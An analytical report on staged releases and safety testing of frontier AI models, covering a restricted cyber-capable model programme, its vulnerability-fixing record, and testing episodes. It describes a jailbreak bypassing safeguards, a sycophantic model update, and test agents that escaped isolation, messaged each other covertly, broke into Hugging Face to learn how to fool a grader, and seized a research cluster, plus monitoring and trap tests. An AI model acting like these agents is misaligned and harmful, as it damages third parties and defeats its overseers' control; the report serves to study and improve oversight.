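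That discovery prompted the US government to intervene, which for the first time led a developer to suspend general access to a model. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Fortune, 2026) that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Albergotti reported the same directive in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Semafor, 2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

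Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In a blog post cited by Kahn, Anthropic said it was a narrow jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities in one specific instance, and that the same technique would work on public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who said the company had not taken the government's request for fixes seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

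The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem Amazon's researchers had found. The new safeguards sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and users soon complained that they also interfered with ordinary coding and basic biology. The shutdown closed one route around the safeguards, but for up to 19 days it also took the models away from people using them for defence.

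### How long the head start lasted

The length of the head start depends on which defenders one has in mind and on when attackers got something comparable. These are the possible lengths, counted from three starting points:

| Starting point | Until Fable 5's release (June 9) | Until GLM-5.3's weights (about August 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the model (February) | 3.3 to 4.2 months | 6 to 7 months |
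| Glasswing partners get access (April 7) | 63 days | 143 days |
| Everyone else gets Fable 5 (June 9) | None | 80 days |

The most useful estimate of the Glasswing partners' head start is 143 days. It assumes that Fable 5's safeguards kept most attackers away from its strongest abilities, and that GLM-5.3 was about as dangerous as Mythos Preview. If the safeguards had failed completely in June, the head start would have been 63 days. Defenders outside Glasswing had at most 80 days, or 61 excluding the shutdown, and the model they used declined some of their questions.

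The February figure overstates what defenders gained, because nobody outside Anthropic could use the model for the first five to nine weeks. But Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, and said in May that it had been doing so for a few months.

An open-weight rival ends a head start more completely than a hosted one, because attackers can remove its safeguards and no company can monitor them or ban their accounts. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones before GLM-5.3 appeared. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar performance and counted the months between their releases.

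AISI used 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The main long attack had 32 steps, targeted a company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

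In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar estimate, judging the model's cybersecurity abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2, with a score of 32% on ExploitBench.

These lags describe the period before Mythos Preview's jump, and AISI warned against using them to predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. The first real test was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models that Z.ai tested.

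Anthropic described the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview as nearly closed. Its *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models directly. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent and the two models equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

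Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That was January or February, when the strongest released models were weaker than Mythos Preview. If that is right, the head start had not fully ended when Z.ai published the weights in August.

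The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, using 13 simulated attacks that each had several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. This reliance on memory is a reason to be careful with scores on known flaws, including the one Z.ai advertised.

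GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview at building exploits for the targets Anthropic chose, but somewhat weaker across a wider range of tasks. The narrower skill may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

### What Z.ai's two weeks could achieve

Z.ai also staged its release, delaying the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. An expert told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

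The delay was too short to give much protection. According to Anthropic's progress report, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A partner who found such a flaw on the first day might therefore have had a fix by the last day, leaving users no time to install it.

The safeguards were also weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Irregular's testers met no refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

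*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT licence after the two weeks. It contrasted Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cybersecurity models. A company that hosts its own model can extend a restricted stage when problems appear, as Anthropic in effect had to do in June. Z.ai gave up that option when it released the weights at the end of August.

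Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and they did gain something from it. The company offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. But attackers could also download GLM-5.3, so defenders could gain an advantage only by acting faster.

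### What defenders fixed

Glasswing's results are clearest at companies that repaired their own software. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

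Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects went more slowly. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them severe. Security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated severe and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and severe. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 severe flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

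Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. It was early in the 90 days that researchers conventionally allow before publishing a flaw, and some maintainers had fixed problems without announcing the fixes. But many maintainers are volunteers with little spare time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later counts suggest that time alone did not solve the problem. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings in Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and updated his audit in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

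| Anthropic's open-source findings | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by Claude models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The September audit came about 11 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it shows roughly what the head start had achieved in open-source software. More than 23,000 possible flaws had not yet entered the ledger. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the nearly 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Assuming maintainers knew about all of these from the first day, the head-start formula gives a repair rate of about 2% a month. The true rate was higher, because maintainers learned of many flaws much later.

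VulnCheck sells data on software vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in being seen as a better guide to them than Anthropic. But anyone can check most of its figures, because the ledger and VulnCheck's list of the flaws it attributes to Anthropic are both public.

The figures have gaps, and most of them make Glasswing look less effective than it was. In September, Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its ledger. Garrity took the mismatch as a sign of careless record-keeping. If 421 is correct, the repair rate doubles but is still low. By November, Garrity had linked Anthropic to 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Maintainers usually publish such an entry around the time they issue a fix, so his list suggests that the figure of 217 is far too low.

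The ledger also leaves out the part of Glasswing that seems to have worked best. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes in the November ledger. VulnCheck's main conclusion, that Glasswing overwhelmed maintainers with poor findings, is therefore much better supported for open-source projects than for the whole programme.

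The trend for those projects is discouraging, because reporting a flaw to its maintainer doesn't make software safer until the flaw is fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic listed another 4,613 findings but only 15 more fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the November count, in which 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

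### How good the findings were

The number of flaws judged severe also falls after review. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own work, but the firms that checked Anthropic's findings in May also confirmed only 62.4% as severe. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 10,000 severe flaws from May would be confirmed.

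Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, since the ledger lists far more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixes. The claim and the ledger are partly compatible, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else has already reported. But a duplicate reduces the credit due to Mythos, since someone found the flaw without Anthropic's report. Garrity blames the growing number of duplicates on Anthropic's delay in reporting findings. In September, he had already found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before hearing from the company.

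Results for curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, were mixed. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. In October, Anthropic launched a service that scans projects at their maintainers' request and leaves more of the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from this service, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. A well-kept project like curl may have few serious flaws left to find, so these results probably understate what the same search would find elsewhere. They also show how much checking a maintainer may have to do for each real flaw.

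### Whether defenders needed Mythos

Whether the restricted release deserves credit for these repairs depends on what defenders would have found with the models already on sale. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

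Other evidence suggests that defenders could have done much of the work without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Anthropic said that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than ten times the number of fixes in the September ledger, although the two lists may count flaws differently. The customers were quick because they owned the code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

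Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite, since Mythos Preview found ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had. The comparison wasn't controlled. Mozilla may have searched longer or used better tools the second time, and the two models examined different versions of the browser. Still, a difference that large is hard to explain by effort alone.

Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for judging the release because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers also need a working exploit. If Mythos Preview's main advantage was in building exploits, keeping it from attackers may have prevented more harm than giving it to defenders did. Access still helped defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows which repairs are urgent. For wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, the model built an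 exploit that would have let attackers forge the certificates that identify websites. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

The restriction's effect on attackers depends on what else they could use. AISI observed a similarly large jump in GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April. In June, Anthropic defended its safeguards by arguing that the jailbreak of Fable 5 revealed nothing that GPT-5.5 could not do. This also implied that some of the abilities Anthropic had withheld were already on sale elsewhere. However, the argument applied to a single case, and GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and monitoring, so other companies' hosted models posed less danger than an open-weight one, though still some.

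### Who had to wait

Glasswing's first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to use the model and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. Small companies, hospitals and local governments mostly had to wait, although they often have the weakest defences.

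There was a reasonable case for starting with large suppliers. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small organisations that could not have run the model themselves. Each additional user would also have made a leak more likely. Giving more open-source maintainers access to a flaw-finding model would not have helped those who were already asking for fewer reports.

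The exclusion probably did the most harm to medium-sized companies that write their own software. They had the staff to fix what a model found, and no Glasswing partner was likely to scan their code for them. Anthropic offered such companies a scanning tool that ran on its public models, and let verified security professionals use those models with fewer restrictions. The 2,100 repairs with Opus 4.7 suggest this was a useful substitute.

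Safeguards on public models can also block defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could not get American models to help it investigate. Axios reported in August that the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Restricting dangerous abilities can therefore leave victims of an attack dependent on open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

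Some commentators concluded that restriction was pointless. An article in Lawfare argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5. The advice about security is sensible, but a few months' delay may still help, because better security takes time to build. In open-source software, at least, defenders needed much more time than they got.

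### What attackers did

By November, VulnCheck had found that attackers had exploited only two (0.45%) of the 442 catalogued flaws attributable to Anthropic. One might expect many more to have been exploited if Mythos had found flaws that attackers were eager to use. Garrity took the low figure as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that attackers exploit about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady as the total has risen sharply. At that rate, attackers would exploit about six of Anthropic's 442. Chance would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, so the lower figure may reflect a real difference.

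A successful programme would also produce a low rate. Defenders found these flaws first and often had a patch ready when they published them. Attackers also have less reason to use a flaw that many people have repaired. In addition, VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and most of the flaws had been public for a few months at most. As with GPT-2, supporters of the delay and sceptics would both have predicted few attacks.

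The steady 1.4% rate is somewhat reassuring about AI-assisted hacking in general, since it gives no sign that a larger share of flaws now leads to attacks. But if the number of published flaws doubles while the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published flaws in 2026 by early November. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each exploited flaw causes.

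Some attackers appear to have used open models. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making such attacks cheaper. AISI's price estimates support this concern. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the slightly older DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

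VulnCheck made its November count only about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the count is weak evidence of what attackers will eventually do with such a model. More than 30,000 of Anthropic's findings were still not in the public ledger, and other people can now look for the same flaws with GLM-5.3. If attackers start to exploit many of them, the danger was real and the head start was too short. It would be more informative to compare projects that repaired Mythos's findings before September with similar projects that did not. If both groups suffer equally few attacks, the repairs probably made little difference. If the unrepaired projects suffer many more, the head start helped, and researchers could estimate how much if they had Anthropic's unpublished records of which flaws it reported and when.

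## Cases where testing changed a decision, missed a harm or caused one

OpenAI and Anthropic had already decided that GPT-2 and Claude Mythos needed holding back when they staged the releases. One way to judge whether testing leads to such decisions is to look at cases where a company had a specific test result, and ask what it did and whether it would have done the same without the test. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to attempt this, though the companies wrote most of the documents themselves, after they knew the outcome.

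### Claude Opus 4: protections planned before the tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time. Its framework applied these to any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied them to models that Anthropic could not yet show were well short of that ability.

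Opus 4 fell into the uncertain group. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, including tests of acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to the threshold.

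Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but press coverage made the result sound firmer. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a TIME report that evaluators found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic's new protections against misuse were filters that check both what users send and what the model writes, and payments to outsiders who reported jailbreaks that got past the filters. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One of these, described in its *Activating ASL3 protections*, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

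Anthropic would probably have done most of this regardless of the Opus 4 test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February, it decided to protect its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed protections, partly to get practice before they became necessary. It had already invited outsiders to attack the new filters on Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 is therefore a weaker example of a test changing a decision than it first appears.

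The tests of Sonnet 3.7 are a better example of the early warning that critics of testing doubt developers will get. The model was well below the threshold but showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks. Anthropic cites this improvement and the general pace of progress as its reasons for expecting that a coming model would need more protection. The tests could give this warning because the ability grew gradually from one model to the next, which developers can't count on.

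Test results may also have determined which models got the protections. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and left it under the older rules because its scores did not come near the threshold. But Anthropic had promised the new protections only for its most advanced model, so it might have made the same choice without any scores.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Removing them for that reason would have been a clearer case of testing changing a decision, because the company did not otherwise plan to remove them.

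### GPT-4o: good scores for a bad update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

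OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the update had been through. Fixed tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, who were not involved in this problem. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

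Only the employees who try out each new model by hand had doubts. Some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI put good test results ahead of its human testers' vague unease and released the update. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the human testers. OpenAI also called the release "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. A rule that blocked every such update would have stopped this one, along with an unknown number of harmless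 ones.

The A/B test was flawed because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on those same ratings. The test was therefore checking whether users liked a model that had been trained to please them, which is a simple case of Goodhart's law. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without fixing this flaw.

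OpenAI had also tested each change separately, but this did not reveal the problem because each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Public use revealed the problem within three days. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the update for up to five days. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

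The tests OpenAI ran before release played no part in the withdrawal, but they did influence the release, since OpenAI says it went ahead because of positive signals from users who had tried the model in an A/B test. If that is right, measurement changed the decision for the worse. Without the A/B test, the testers' doubts would have been the most recent evidence from people who had used the model, and OpenAI might have given them more weight.

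The episode also gives some support to releasing in order to learn. People noticed the fault quickly, and OpenAI could reverse it because the model ran on its own servers. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had watched for something other than user approval. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to offer an early version to volunteers for direct feedback.

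### The Hugging Face incident: a test that did the damage

In July 2026, an OpenAI test caused harm when several models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a known flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that it uses in its products. This makes sense when measuring capability, because a model that refuses a task looks weaker than it is. But OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, although these already covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. It could have used the monitors even with refusals turned off, because a monitor that only observes need not affect the capability score.

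METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates the scale of the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (separate running copies of its models) and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the record was enormous and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of it.

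The attackers were therefore only a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched. By dividing up the work and sharing what they found, they reached milestones that METR concluded none could have reached alone. A behavioural test that ran one agent at a time would have missed this, however many times testers repeated it. Some agents declined to join the attack, describing it in their reasoning as unethical.

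Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role.

#### How the test's design contributed

Many of the benchmark's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and the agents that reasoned the most were the main drivers of the attack. Agents kept trying riskier things when they had a hopeless task, a lot of room to reason and no approved way to give up.

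In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents had read that the benchmark's scoring program would also check whether an answer had been obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

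#### What it cost, and who could have stopped it

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also used people's accounts on four other services. Afterwards they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build better cyber defences.

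OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle security incidents do not learn how significant this is |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
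| July 4 to 6 | Agents overload an internal service, and staff find that they had taken control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and closes the routes it knows about |
| July 7 | Repairs are complete | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The next day, OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
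| July 19 to 20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI begins stopping the runs and tells Hugging Face |

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) emphasised that OpenAI took about a week to learn of the breach. The June 27 alert is more damaging, because staff had correctly identified the source of the trouble two weeks before the attack and still let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

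OpenAI later tested whether its other safeguards would have helped. It found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also concluded that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

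These findings make it plausible that ordinary precautions would have been enough, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident and so knew what to look for. Someone also has to stop the run when an alert is raised, and the alert in June did not lead anyone to do so. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

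#### Whether the harm belongs to testing

Training was arguably as much to blame as testing. The agents first left messages for each other and reached the internet during training runs in May, and OpenAI was going to train these models whether or not it tested them. It might therefore have had a similar incident even if it had never run ExploitGym.

But the attack came out of an evaluation in which OpenAI had combined very difficult hacking tasks with weak supervision. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. The harm should count against testing, but it was avoidable. Better containment and monitoring would have removed much of the danger and kept most of the information, whereas stopping such tests would have left OpenAI knowing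 less about models it was building anyway.

The incident gave OpenAI evidence about its models' cybersecurity capabilities that its benchmark had not. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High in cybersecurity, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. A real company's defences are a more realistic test than a benchmark, but nobody should test a model on them without permission.

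### GPT-6 Astra: separating the test from the incident

On August 6, less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in another model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI reached this conclusion after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever the company's release plans.

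Several restrictions followed in August, and it is tempting to credit them all to the test. OpenAI's own accounts allow a rough separation:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The incident |
| Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | The incident |
| Required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol train or take tests with tools | The incident |
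| Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The test |
| Extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools inside the company | The test |
| Held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, the main one until August 28 | Probably both |
| Kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions from most users at release | Mainly the test |

OpenAI's two-week training pause is the most disputed case. The company first described the pause in detail on August 18, citing both the incident and Astra's result as reasons for urgency. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and pointed to the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical level. A reader could conclude from this that the test result led OpenAI to pause training.

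On September 1, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The timing fits this account. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He spoke on August 5, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

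The Astra result still changed what OpenAI did. As soon as it had the result, OpenAI began a new pause on Astra work and wider monitoring of the model. It might eventually have tightened its rules for Astra anyway, given what had happened in July, but without the result it would have had less reason to single out that model. The July incident probably also made the test more effective, because a company that has just broken into another one by accident is likely to take a warning about hacking ability more seriously. No one can say how OpenAI would have responded to the same scores in June, before it happened.

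#### From the warning to the release

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. In the most persuasive tests, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could use the model for defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked more advanced functions such as building exploits. A small group of testers got those functions first, and vetted defenders were to get them later.

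That was 27 days after the first warning. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay, but the length of the delay is unknown because the company had not announced a release date. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened their safeguards at each launch, so Astra would have had some limits on its cyber functions even without the Critical rating, which probably made them stricter.

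A sceptic could say that the highest danger rating in OpenAI's framework delayed a product by a few weeks at most. A defender could answer that the framework calls for a halt only until the safeguards are good enough, and that OpenAI used the time to build them. They would disagree only about whether the safeguards were sufficient, a judgement OpenAI made itself.

### What the pauses and the monitoring cost

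OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first. On September 1, some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold.

The resources that the monitoring uses are easier to estimate. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this requires roughly 20% more computing, though the amount varies widely between kinds of work. If a company has a fixed supply of computers, a 20% increase means it can do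 about 17% less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2).

Over a year, the monitoring may be a larger sacrifice than the pause, which lasted two weeks, or about 4% of a year, and covered only some of OpenAI's training. The comparison is loose, because the two affect different work and a delay at a critical moment can matter more than its length. But monitoring costs money for as long as a company runs it, even though a temporary pause attracts more headlines.

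Monitoring can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use outside the company too, and the monitor stops a task if the model appears to be exceeding its authority. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the work continues, while programs that connect directly to the model lose the task. The monitor may stop some agents by mistake, including those that run for a long time.

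Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If that position is wrong, OpenAI took on the burden of a precaution that Anthropic skipped.

### Testing the next model for the same fault

The incident gave OpenAI the idea for its trap test. Its engineers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the hidden text in a nearby system outside the assignment. Breaking into that system was about as hard as solving one of the benchmark's easier tasks, so a model that was failing at its real task had a realistic way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went after the planted copy 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

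Astra had a strong incentive to cheat, since it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of its attempts. OpenAI had penalised cheating in many other tasks but had not trained Astra on traps of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation.

In a related test of the agents' tendency to communicate, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where earlier messages urged it to take improper actions such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

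These are large improvements on the behaviour that caused the damage in July, but several things limit what they establish:

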